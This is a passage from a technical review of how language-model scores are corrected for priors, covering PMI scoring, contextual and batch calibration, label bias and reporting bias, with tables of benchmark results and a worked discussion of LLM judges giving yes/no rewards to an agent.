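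The largest effects were consistent across all eight models. PMI beat the raw score on OpenBookQA by 16 to 26 points and lost to it on ARC-Easy by 4 to 10 points. Chance variation in the questions would not produce this pattern, so the cause must lie in the tests.

Holtzman and colleagues looked for an explanation by reading the questions. In HellaSwag, GPT-2 itself wrote the candidate endings, and a second model filtered them. The wrong endings stay on topic but read oddly on their own. A reader can often pick the right ending by how natural it sounds, with little help from the preceding passage, but the division in PMI removes naturalness from the score, among other things. In ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases, such as the statement that clouds form when ocean water evaporates and then condenses in the air. Questions went into the easy set if a simple program could answer them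 by retrieving text or counting which words occur together. Common phrases are therefore more likely to be right, and PMI penalizes them for being common.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length-averaging works as a rough prior, because if all tokens are about equally frequent, a string's log prior falls in proportion to its length. But averaging must also do something else on HellaSwag, where it raised accuracy by 20 points over raw scoring while mutual-information scoring lowered it by 4.

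### When the prior is a clue

The unconditional column supports a more general explanation, which Holtzman and colleagues do not develop. On OpenBookQA, choosing the answer with the highest prior is right only 10.6% of the time, much less often than guessing. The wrong options in that test are usually the more probable strings, so the raw score is biased toward them, and dividing by the prior removes that bias. On HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, the prior alone does much better than guessing, so dividing by it discards useful information.

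Across the nine tests, PMI tends to gain less when the unconditional score beats guessing by more (correlation −0.81, or −0.69 without OpenBookQA). Nine tests are few, and COPA is an exception, since its prior is mildly helpful and PMI still gains four points. But one would expect a negative correlation, because PMI is the raw log score minus the log prior.

How probable the wrong options are as strings depends on how people built each test. Some wrote tempting distractors out of common words, while HellaSwag uses distractors generated by a model. We can therefore learn a good deal about OpenBookQA's wrong answers from a gain of 25 points on that test.

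An earlier use of the same idea also gave mixed results. When OpenAI's researchers introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020), their standard score for multiple-choice tests was the length average. They also tried dividing the answer's probability by its probability after the bare string "Answer:" or "A:". Wiegreffe and colleagues note that this improved validation results on only 5 of 17 datasets, and call it somewhat contradictory to the later findings. The contradiction may be small, because those five could mostly be tests on which PMI did well again in 2021. According to Holtzman and colleagues, the GPT-3 researchers reported the method for ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, which make five datasets if the two parts of ARC and of RACE are counted separately.

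### COPA Flipped

Higher accuracy does not show that competition between wordings was the problem, so Holtzman and colleagues tested this using COPA. Each COPA question links a cause to an effect, so it can be reversed. In the original form, the model scores "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as continuations of "The bar closed because". In the reversed form, called COPA Flipped, it scores "the bar closed" after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". The scored string is the same for both options, so neither option can lose probability to its own synonyms.

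In this example the reversal worked as intended. In the original form, GPT-3's raw score favoured the crowd as the reason the bar closed, though bars usually close because of the hour. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, so the second string was some 55 times less probable although it explains the closure just as well. After the reversal, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 given either time, and the right answer scored highest. PMI on the original form also picked the right answer.

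The results for the whole test are much less clear.

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | Raw, COPA | Raw, COPA Flipped | Change | PMI, COPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 68.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 74.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8 | 76.8 | +1.0 | 77.0 |
| 13 billion | 79.2 | 79.0 | −0.2 | 84.2 |
| 175 billion | 85.2 | 83.6 | −1.6 | 89.2 |

If competition between answer strings was lowering raw accuracy, removing it should have raised raw accuracy to about the level of PMI. PMI is about four points more accurate than the raw score on the original questions, but the reversal changed raw accuracy by −0.2 points on average. With 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of nearly two points, so none of the four changes is distinguishable from noise. The GPT-2 results fit the hypothesis slightly better, with changes of +2.2, −0.6, +1.0 and +4.0.

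Holtzman and colleagues nevertheless conclude that surface form competition is the main reason the other scores do worse. One of their arguments is that all the methods except the unconditional score perform equally well on COPA Flipped. This result had to happen because the scored string is the same for both options. Its length and prior are therefore also the same, and dividing two numbers by the same constant cannot change which is larger.

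Their better argument is that the reversed sentences are less natural, because "so" and "because" are not perfect opposites. By the symmetry of mutual information, PMI on the original questions should agree with the scores on the reversed ones, yet it is about four points higher for GPT-3. If awkward phrasing explains that gap, removing the competition could have gained four points that the phrasing cancelled out. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't separately measure the effect of awkward phrasing, so the result is weak support for the causal claim.

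Even a clear improvement would have left another ambiguity, because reversing the question removes the prior of the *event* along with the prior of its wording. For example, the probability that a bar closes given that it is crowded does not depend on how often bars are crowded. Separating the two priors would require an experiment that holds the event constant and varies the words, as the comparison of 3 AM with 3:30 does for a single question.

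### Measuring the competition

Wiegreffe and colleagues pointed out that earlier work had judged remedies for surface form competition only by accuracy, which can rise for other reasons. They set out to measure the competition itself, which they defined as a sum over the options. Each option contributes the total probability of all strings that share its meaning, minus the probability of the option as written.

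Nobody can list every synonym, so this quantity can't be computed exactly, but it can be bounded. The *probability mass on answer choices* is the sum of the probabilities of the options exactly as written. The total probability of the synonyms is at most 1 minus that sum. If this bound is smaller than the gap between the two most probable options, competition cannot have changed the model's choice.

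In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for all other strings. Even if all of those strings were synonyms of "puddle", adding their probability to that of "puddle" would give only 0.45, still less than that of "whirlpool bath".

The simplest way to shrink the leftover probability is to list the options in the prompt, preferably with a worked example that also lists its options. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried this with six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Three of the models, Meta's OPT 30B and the GPT-3 versions curie and davinci, had been trained only to predict text. The other three had had further training, two of them specifically on following instructions. One prompt format gave only the question, another added the options as a plain list, and a third labeled them with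 letters and had the model answer with a letter.

The table shows the accuracy on MMLU with one worked example in the prompt. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Question only: raw | Question only: PMI | Lettered options: raw | Lettered options: PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 33.9 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3 curie | 34.2 | 36.9 | 26.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 38.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 | 28.8 |
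| davinci-instruct-beta | 38.1 | 42.1 | 40.1 | 30.1 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 34.2 | 39.9 | 54.3 | 38.3 |
| text-davinci-003 | 47.5 | 51.9 | 65.3 | 52.9 |

When the prompt contained only the question, every model put less than 5% of its probability on the options. When the prompt also included lettered options, every model put more than 97% on them, and for 78% to 100% of the questions, competition could not have affected the answer. But removing the competition does not guarantee better answers. The raw accuracy of OPT 30B and curie fell almost to the level of guessing. On CommonsenseQA, OPT 30B's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 18.4%, slightly below guessing.

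In a related experiment, Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the effects of the question and the answer options separately. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the probability on them from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only another 3 points, but it raised accuracy by about 12 points. A model can see from the options which strings are allowed, and the question helps it choose the right one.

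When the prompt left out the answer options, PMI improved accuracy in all but two cases, both small losses for OPT 30B on CommonsenseQA. The experiment also reproduced the most striking result of Holtzman and colleagues. Without worked examples, PMI raised davinci's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 33.6% to 57.8%, compared with 33.2% to 58.0% in the original. When the prompt included the options, PMI usually lowered the accuracy of the models that had gained most from having the options in the prompt. FLAN-T5 lost 16 points on MMLU and 19 on CommonsenseQA with lettered options. PMI again did best on OpenBookQA, where it produced some gains even with the options in the prompt.

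The losses probably occur because listing the options in the prompt already corrects for how rare their wording is. Once "whirlpool bath" appears in the prompt, a model can repeat it about as easily as "cup". But the denominator came from a prompt with no list, where "whirlpool bath" is still very improbable, so the division compensates for a disadvantage that no longer exists. This mismatch cannot fully explain the losses, because Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried removing it by putting the options into the denominator's prompt, and that worked less well.

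The penalty Wiegreffe and colleagues describe for answers that suit many different questions may also reduce PMI's accuracy somewhat. The stock phrases in ARC-Easy could be such answers.

The ceiling can rule out harm from competition when the leftover probability is small, but it cannot prove harm, because a large leftover may belong to irrelevant strings. With the question alone, the condition for ruling out competition held for at most 20% of the answers in any combination of model and test. This is the format in which PMI helps, so the experiments do not show why it helps there.

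In line with the table, they recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and applying PMI for models trained only to predict text. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend labeling the options with letters and leaving the scores uncorrected. They had no pair of models that differed only in instruction tuning, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect general ability.

### Current use

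PMI scoring is still used to evaluate small models. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models with 470 million parameters each and chose the score for each test by following OLMES, a published standard for evaluating language models. They used PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt. For ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, MMLU and two other tests, they divided the log-probability by the number of characters. Their prompts left out the answer options, a format they consider more suitable for smaller models.

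This allocation closely matches the 2021 results, in which PMI was the best score on all three of the tests that still use it and a length correction was best on HellaSwag. PMI is now one of several settings that evaluators choose from for each test. They can do this because the tests have answer keys. Someone designing a reward for a kitchen robot has no answer key to show whether the model's prior for a fire is a bias to remove or useful information.

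For larger models, prompt format tends to matter more. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by the maintainers of a widely used evaluation program, compares formats. On ARC-Challenge, listing the options raised Mixtral-8x7B's score from 56.7% to 81.3% but lowered the older GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%. Biderman and colleagues add that many commercial services do not reveal the log-probabilities this kind of scoring needs. Outside researchers therefore often cannot compute PMI for those models in the usual way.

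*PromptNCE* (2026) estimates PMI by asking a model multiple-choice questions. Each prompt gives a context and several candidate labels, and asks which label belongs to the context. One candidate is the true label, and the others are sampled at random from the overall distribution of labels. The rationale is that comparing a few labels is easier for a model than giving a sound probability for one label in isolation.

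*Dynamic PMI-Guided Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea while a model generates text. The method alters the input's context, syntax or meaning, then favours words that are more likely given the original input than given the altered one. It aims to suppress patterns learned from the training text so that the output follows what the authors call causal logic. The paper reports better factual accuracy and more robust reasoning.

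The comparison is causal only in the sense that it measures how much a change in the prompt changes the output. It does not establish what causes what in a kitchen. If the altered input still mentions cooking, the comparison may well reduce a model's tendency to write about fires, but by the argument of the previous section, it would also reduce the part of that tendency that reflects real fires.

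### Test accuracy and over-reported events

PMI favours the cause most strongly associated with an effect, which may not be the most common one. In the bar example, "it was 3 AM" scored higher than the crowd because the hour is strongly associated with bars closing. This result appears to correct for reporting bias, since writers seldom mention such an ordinary cause, but a rare cause can have an even stronger association. Had the options been "it was 3 AM" and "its licence had expired", the licence might well have scored higher, although far more bars close because of the hour.

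The mathematics behind *PromptNCE* makes it possible to say what a test of this kind rewards. Suppose a question consists of one true outcome and several distractors, and the author picks the distractors at random from the overall distribution P(y). For someone who knows all the probabilities, the chance that candidate *i* is the true one is

P(yᵢ | x) / P(yᵢ), divided by the sum of the same ratio over all the candidates.

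The best strategy on such a test is therefore to choose the outcome with the highest PMI. If the author draws distractors from another distribution q(y), then q(yᵢ) replaces P(yᵢ) in the formula. If all distractors are equally likely, the best strategy is to choose the most probable outcome. So whether dividing by the prior raises accuracy depends on how the wrong answers were chosen, which fits the contrast between OpenBookQA and HellaSwag.

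The invented kitchen figures from the previous section show how much the two strategies can differ. Fires are 1% of accidents after someone has left oil on the heat and 0.1% of cooking accidents in general; the rest are spoilt meals. An examiner writes a question for each accident that followed hot oil, with what happened as the right answer and a distractor drawn from cooking accidents in general, then discards the questions whose two options are the same. Before the discards, 0.01 × 0.999 of the questions have a fire as the right answer and a spoilt meal as the distractor, and 0.99 × 0.001 have the reverse. "Fire" is therefore correct in 91% of the remaining questions, even though only 1% of the accidents were fires.

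PMI always chooses the fire, so it scores 91% on this test. It would still score 91% if writers mentioned each fire 100 times as often as each spoilt meal, because a constant reporting rate cancels in the division. High accuracy here would be evidence that the scores capture the connection between hot oil and fire despite the over-reporting of fires.

If the examiner uses the same accidents but always offers both options, "fire" and "spoilt meal", PMI again chooses the fire and scores 1%. Always answering "spoilt meal" would score 99%. With the same over-reporting, the raw score does no better than PMI, because the text odds of 1.01 also slightly favour the fire.

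The published tests don't exactly match either quiz. Their outcomes were not sampled from the world, nor their distractors from a known distribution, and none of the nine tests above includes data on how often the events in its answers happen. The results are good evidence that dividing by the prior can help a model choose among a few given strings, but they can't be used to determine whether the model's estimate for a kitchen fire is too high, or by how much.

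## Classification experiments with content-free inputs and other estimates of the prior

A classifier chooses from the same few labels for every input, so a preference for one label affects every case. For the same reason, one estimate of the prior can be used for every input with a given prompt, whereas a multiple-choice test needs a new prior for each answer. The methods differ mainly in where the estimate comes from. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) writes three of them as the same division with different denominators: the label's probability after "N/A", its average probability after random words from the task, and its average probability over a batch of real inputs.

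### How the prompt shifts the prior

Zhao and colleagues illustrate their method with a prompt that contains two labelled film reviews, "Subpar acting" (negative) and "Beautiful film" (positive), followed by a review to classify. To measure the prior, they replace the third review with "N/A". With this input, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, so after the division a review counts as positive only if its original probability of "Positive" is above 61.8%.

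Each prompt needs its own estimate because the worked examples shift the prior. Besides common token bias, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favours labels that appear often among the examples or near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the 2.7-billion-parameter version classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. In another prompt with two reviews, swapping their order lowered accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. Calibration corrects for both effects, although neither comes from word frequency in the training text. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that common wording caused the errors.

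### Results with GPT-3

The 2021 experiments used three sizes of GPT-3 and the older GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues put up to eight worked examples in the prompt and repeated each test with five random sets of examples. The table gives the average accuracy of the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on six of their tests.

| Test | No examples: raw | No examples: calibrated | Eight examples: raw | Eight examples: calibrated |
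|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 22.0 | 59.7 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
| AGNews (4 news topics) | 43.9 | 73.9 | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| TREC (6 types of question) | 47.4 | 57.4 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.6 | 75.8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 57.8 | 57.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| LAMA (facts) | 23.5 | 30.1 | 63.8 | 63.6 |

The largest gain was on DBPedia, where GPT-3 had predicted "book" far more often than "artist". But a single worked example raised the raw accuracy there from 22.0% to 79.3%, more than calibration achieved without any examples. With eight examples, calibration made almost no difference on SST-2 and LAMA.

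In LAMA, the model completes sentences such as "Obama was born in". GPT-3 often answered with a well-known name such as "America" when the right answer was an obscure one. Zhao and colleagues estimated the prior with the prompt "N/A was born in", which measures how readily the model names each place as a birthplace when the prompt specifies no person. That prior reflects both how often people are born in a place and how often text mentions it.

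Zhao and colleagues also used the correct labels of a validation set to search for the best divisors on AGNews. Contextual calibration came close to this "oracle" without using any labels, so better divisors could have fixed few of the remaining errors on that test.

The choice of placeholder mattered more. The next table compares several, with one worked example for SST-2 and none for AGNews.

| Content-free input | SST-2 | AGNews |
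|---|---|---|
| None (raw score) | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| A marker for a masked word | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Random letters, first string | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Random letters, second string | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| Average of "N/A", the marker and the empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |

Every content-free string improved on the raw score, but on SST-2 the gains ranged from 2.6 to 12.9 points. No one could have predicted from the wording of "the man." that it would do so well there and only moderately on AGNews. Zhao and colleagues chose the average of three strings because it was best on AGNews, then kept it for the other tests. Averaging is a sensible precaution when there are no labels for checking which string works.

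Zhao and colleagues mostly used one-token labels. For longer labels, *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) first normalizes each label's probability by its length and then divides by the content-free prior. A classifier of kitchen accidents would need a similar correction if its labels included "fire" and "meal left too long in the oven".

### Random words from the task

A placeholder contains no information about the subject of the inputs, and that subject can itself bias the model's predictions. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a task of labeling tweets "hate" or "neutral". When GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, received random English words instead of a tweet, it favored neither label. When the random words came from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95,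 although the two classes in the dataset were nearly equal in size.

They proposed using such random texts to estimate the prior:

prior(y) = (1/M) Σⱼ P(y | random text *j*, C)

Here C is the rest of the prompt, including any worked examples. Each random text has as many words as the average input, and M is 20. The method then divides by this prior, as contextual calibration does. It needs only a sample of unlabeled inputs, and about 50 texts were enough to supply the words.

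Fei and colleagues tested the method on 24 datasets with GPT-J and on a subset of them with GPT-3. They report average improvements in Macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every class equal weight, of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3. The gains were largest where the subject matter had the strongest effect. On three sets of tweets (hate, irony and offensive language), GPT-J with eight worked examples scored 50.8 uncorrected, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 when corrected using random words from the tweets.

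"N/A" had a slight bias. Calibrating GPT-J with it on film and product reviews shifted the results towards "positive", and a longer string of "N/A" shifted them further. Since the method divides by the prior, the model must have assigned "negative" a somewhat higher probability for "N/A" than it did on average for the reviews. Random English words did not cause this shift.

Of the classification methods, this one comes closest to dealing with reporting bias. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model that labels patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical notes. Most such notes are about ill people, so ordinary medical words already suggest "sick". In the same way, kitchen logs that mention hot oil may suggest a fire. Random words from such logs could be used to estimate this expectation, and the division would remove it. But if most patients at a clinic really are sick, the division also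 removes an expectation that is correct. The tweets could not reveal this problem because their classes were nearly balanced.

### Averages over real inputs

Both kinds of artificial input can fail when a task involves comparing two texts. In *Batch Calibration*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) studied QNLI, a test in which the model predicts whether a sentence answers a question. The content-free prompt uses "N/A" for both the question and the sentence. Because the two match, the model may well predict that one follows from the other. Random words can also happen to be related, which can cause the same problem.

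Their alternative is to average over the inputs that the model actually has to classify. For a batch of M inputs,

score(y) = log P(y | x, C) − (1/M) Σᵢ log P(y | xᵢ, C)

The method chooses the label whose score on this input is highest relative to its average score across inputs, so a label that scores highly on every input gains no advantage. Averaging over about ten unlabelled inputs gave good results. When inputs arrive gradually, one can update the average with each new batch.

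Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on 13 tests with two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, using one worked example per class.

| Method | Smaller model: average | Smaller model: QNLI | Larger model: average | Larger model: QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 66.2 | 81.2 | 75.2 | 64.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 62.4 | 56.9 | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Random words from the task | 65.0 | 65.6 | 76.9 | 69.0 |
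| Batch average | 74.4 | 82.5 | 81.1 | 87.9 |

Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's accuracy on QNLI by 24 points but raised the larger model's by 5, so using the same placeholder twice is not always harmful. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that the drop occurs because "N/A" twice gives "entailment" too high a prior. However, dividing by too high a prior should make the model choose "entailment" too seldom, and they describe the corrected predictions as biased towards it. The drop in accuracy is better established than its cause.

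However, the batch average lowered the larger model's accuracy on two tests of whether texts are paraphrases, from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP and from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC. A version with adjustable strength, which needs some labelled data, raised the smaller model's average accuracy by another percentage point.

The batch average has a more basic weakness when the classes differ in size. If a model's probabilities are sound, their average over many inputs equals the true share of each class, so dividing by that average removes correct information about how common each class is. In TREC, the test on types of question, 28% of questions ask for a description and 2% for the meaning of an abbreviation. Suppose a sound model gives one question 60% for "description", 10% for "abbreviation" and 7.5% for each of the other four types. Dividing by the class shares gives 0.60 / 0.28 = 2.1 for "description"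 and 0.10 / 0.02 = 5.0 for "abbreviation", so the method chooses "abbreviation" even though "description" is more likely.

Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, use the formula of Saerens and colleagues to replace the batch average with a new prior. One version assumes the classes are equally common, and another uses class shares the designer already knows. They report that, with GPT-2, their methods beat both the raw scores and contextual calibration, and that a few dozen unlabelled texts were enough.

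### Instruction-tuned models

Contextual calibration works less well on instruction-tuned models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned, on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured bias directly as well as accuracy. One bias measure is the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the classes, divided by its overall accuracy. A model that always outputs "Yes" on a balanced yes/no test gets all of one class right and none of the other, so it scores 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. With two worked examples or none, the Llama-2 models scored 0.6 or more on this measure.

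Contextual calibration improved performance little or not at all, and it made the bias of the instruction-tuned models substantially worse. Calibrating with random words from the task helped when the prompt had few examples, but with eight or more it mostly failed to help the instruction-tuned models. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and strings of random words are so unlike the carefully written inputs used in instruction training that the model's response to them poorly reflects its usual behaviour.

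They therefore estimated the prior from the worked examples themselves. They removed each example from the prompt in turn and had the model label it. They averaged the resulting probabilities over the examples that share a correct label, then across labels, so that labels with more examples did not count for more. With 8 or 16 examples, this method performed much better than both earlier methods and was much less biased, though considerable bias remained.

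Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, used a similar principle with a separate set of labelled questions, drawn equally from each class. They averaged the log-probability of each answer over the set and subtracted that average from that answer's score on each new question. A hundred questions were usually enough. On 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families, they found that this reduced bias while raising or maintaining accuracy. For the smaller Llama 3.1 pair, they also compared it with the two older methods. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on four of their ten tests.

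| Test | Llama 3.1 8B version | Raw accuracy | Contextual calibration | Batch average | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI (yes/no, reading) | Base | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| bAbI | Instruction-tuned | 86.6 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| EWoK (yes/no, everyday knowledge) | Base | 65.9 | +6.6 | +6.0 | +6.6 |
| EWoK | Instruction-tuned | 75.0 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| SNLI (entailment) | Base | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
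| SNLI | Instruction-tuned | 53.4 | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| MMLU social science (four options) | Base | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU social science | Instruction-tuned | 72.6 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

Most of the large gains were with the base model, which had more bias to remove. Contextual calibration did best on SNLI with the base model, although SNLI tests entailment between two texts. It badly hurt performance on the four-option exam questions. A designer could not have predicted this from the 2021 results.

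Bhatt and Ivanova then applied the correction computed for one prompt format to another, keeping the model and the test the same. The formats were the bare question, the question with a line of instructions, and the question with instructions and two examples. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Only 65 of 624 transfers between prompts (10.4%) succeeded. Transfers between models of the same family succeeded equally rarely, and transfers between tests of the same type succeeded 21.9% of the time. Averaged over all the prompt transfers, accuracy did not improve and bias grew slightly, so the strict 80% criterion does not fully explain the low success rate. Anyone who rewords a prompt should estimate the prior again.

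These experiments also leave it unclear how far word frequency explains label bias in newer models. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, gave five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters the same tasks with 20 different pairs of label words. They looked for *collapse*, in which a model gives the same label to nearly every input. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, all five models nearly always answered "circle". But among the 14 collapsed cases in which one label word was at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other, the models chose the more frequent word in only 7, as expected by chance. This small sample doesn't support the idea that frequency determines which label a model prefers.

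Of 45 collapsed conditions, contextual calibration repaired 16, a form of PMI scoring repaired 4, and subtracting the batch average restored balance in all 45. Subtracting the average almost guarantees this balance, since it leaves roughly half the scores on each side of zero. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the 45. In the other nine, the scores contained no information about the input for a correction to recover.

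### Correcting a yes/no reward verdict

The same choice of estimate arises when a language model judges an agent's behaviour. Kwon and colleagues turned a "Yes" or "No" into a reward of 1 or 0, and *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses a reward equal to the probability of "Yes". These answers have priors too. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that current models, including reasoning models, still have extreme biases, some towards "Yes" and others towards "No". (What follows, including the numbers, is the author's inference. None of the classification experiments above trained an agent.)

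The counterpart of a content-free input would be a *content-free trajectory*, a prompt that keeps the task description, objective, question and answer format but blanks out the record of what the agent did. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), that record is a map of the agent's movements drawn in text characters. One could replace it with "N/A", an empty map, or shuffled fragments from many attempts. The judge in that system writes an argument before its verdict, which makes the prior harder to measure because the model would first have to write an argument about a record with no content.

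A blank record can carry meaning that affects the model's answer, as "N/A" does in QNLI. If the objective is to cook without starting a fire, a robot that did nothing has met it, so the model might give "Yes" a probability of 95% after "N/A". Suppose the robot then cooks a meal safely and the model gives "Yes" 90%. The corrected scores are 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0 for "No", so the robot gets no reward for a safe meal. If the objective is to serve dinner, the same blank record suggests failure, and the correction errs toward "Yes".

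Estimating the prior by averaging over the agent's own attempts avoids the need for blank inputs, but the average changes as the agent learns. Suppose the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 90% after a success and 60% after a failure, so that without correction it would approve every attempt. The table shows each probability divided by the batch average, with the results rescaled to add up to 1.

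| Share of attempts that succeed | Average probability of "Yes" | Corrected reward for a success | Corrected reward for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.615 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

The reward for an identical success falls from 0.85 to 0.57 as the agent improves. An agent that always succeeds or always fails would receive 0.5 each time, because every attempt equals the average. Successes still score higher than failures within a batch, so the drift may do little harm to a training method that only compares attempts made at the same time. The drift matters if the method reuses old rewards, or if the designer adds a fixed penalty for something like energy use, because the penalty would grow relative to the reward for success.

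A fixed set of attempts, half of them successes, would keep the rewards at the values in the middle row. Bhatt and Ivanova use this approach, which requires people to label perhaps a hundred attempts. Their transfer results suggest repeating the process whenever the prompt or the judge changes. The set would also need new attempts once the agent behaves in ways the old ones do not cover.

Even a good prior for "Yes" corrects only the judge's overall bias toward "Yes". It does not correct a bias toward predicting a fire whenever the log mentions hot oil. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) addresses a similar problem in classifying biographies, where a model may rely on the person's gender. The usual placeholders have no gender, so correcting that bias requires a separate reference input for each gender, and the researchers average over ten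 biographies per gender. A kitchen judge would need one reference set of logs with hot oil and another without. But hot oil does make fires more likely, and a plain average over the first set would remove that valid association along with the exaggeration.

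## Comparisons with human judgments and known frequencies

Accuracy on a test depends partly on how its designers chose the wrong answers or balanced the classes. To detect reporting bias in a model's scores, researchers have to compare them with a standard outside the text, such as human judgments of what is typical or plausible, or odds calculated from stated numbers. Most studies that do this use uncorrected scores, so they measure the bias, but working out what correcting for the prior would have done requires further argument.

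### Typical colours

Colour is useful for comparing model scores with human judgments because people see it for themselves but seldom mention it in writing when it is obvious. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowd workers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, and turned the ratings into a distribution for each object. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour (such as carrots), 208 with two to four (such as apples) and 115 that can be almost any colour (such as shirts). The distributions are estimates rather than counts, but most people have seen many examples of common objects such as bananas.

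For comparison, they counted how often each colour word came before each object's name in text. In the scanned books, a colour word came before 5.6% of mentions of single-colour objects and 20.3% of mentions of any-colour objects, as expected from reporting bias. For single-colour objects, the colour word used most often with the object's name matched its typical colour only 43.9% of the time.

Paik and colleagues then gave GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT sentences such as "Most bananas are ___" and compared the probabilities of the eleven colour words. For single-colour objects, the best versions of these models gave the typical colour the highest probability 40.4%, 42.9% and 34.3% of the time, which was no better than counting words. These figures favour the models because the researchers used the best-performing sentence template for each object. The models' colour distributions were also closer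 to those in text than to those from people. Models trained on both images and text showed less of this bias, but still had some.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with much larger models. They used a single prompt, "It is known that most bananas have the color", either alone or after worked examples. The table gives results for the single-colour objects. "People" is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human distributions, and "text" is the rank correlation between the model's scores and the book counts. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order.

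| Model (parameters) | No examples: accuracy | People | Text | Five examples: accuracy | People | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (6.7 billion) | 39.9 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 53.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 71.2 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 82.3 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 34.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 53.0 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| PaLM (62 billion) | 44.4 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 73.2 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 53.0 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 80.8 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

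Liu and colleagues conclude that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias, and the models' accuracies support this conclusion. They discuss ten errors by the largest PaLM model and count only one, a red picnic basket, as a clear mistake.

The correlations are a reason for more caution. Without worked examples, even the largest models ranked colours in a way that matched their frequencies in books more closely than human judgments. Adding five examples reversed this, probably because they made it clear that the question was about typical colours. The models had evidently learned a lot about the colours of things, but a prompt without examples did not fully bring out that knowledge. A reward that scores a bare description of an outcome is more like the prompt without examples.

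The comparison with text is also limited because the book counts are not the models' training data and cover only colour words next to the object's name. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned typical colours from longer passages, or learned to associate the word "most" with typical colours. When the prompt contained no examples, rewording it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy over all 521 objects from 55.5% to 62.2%.

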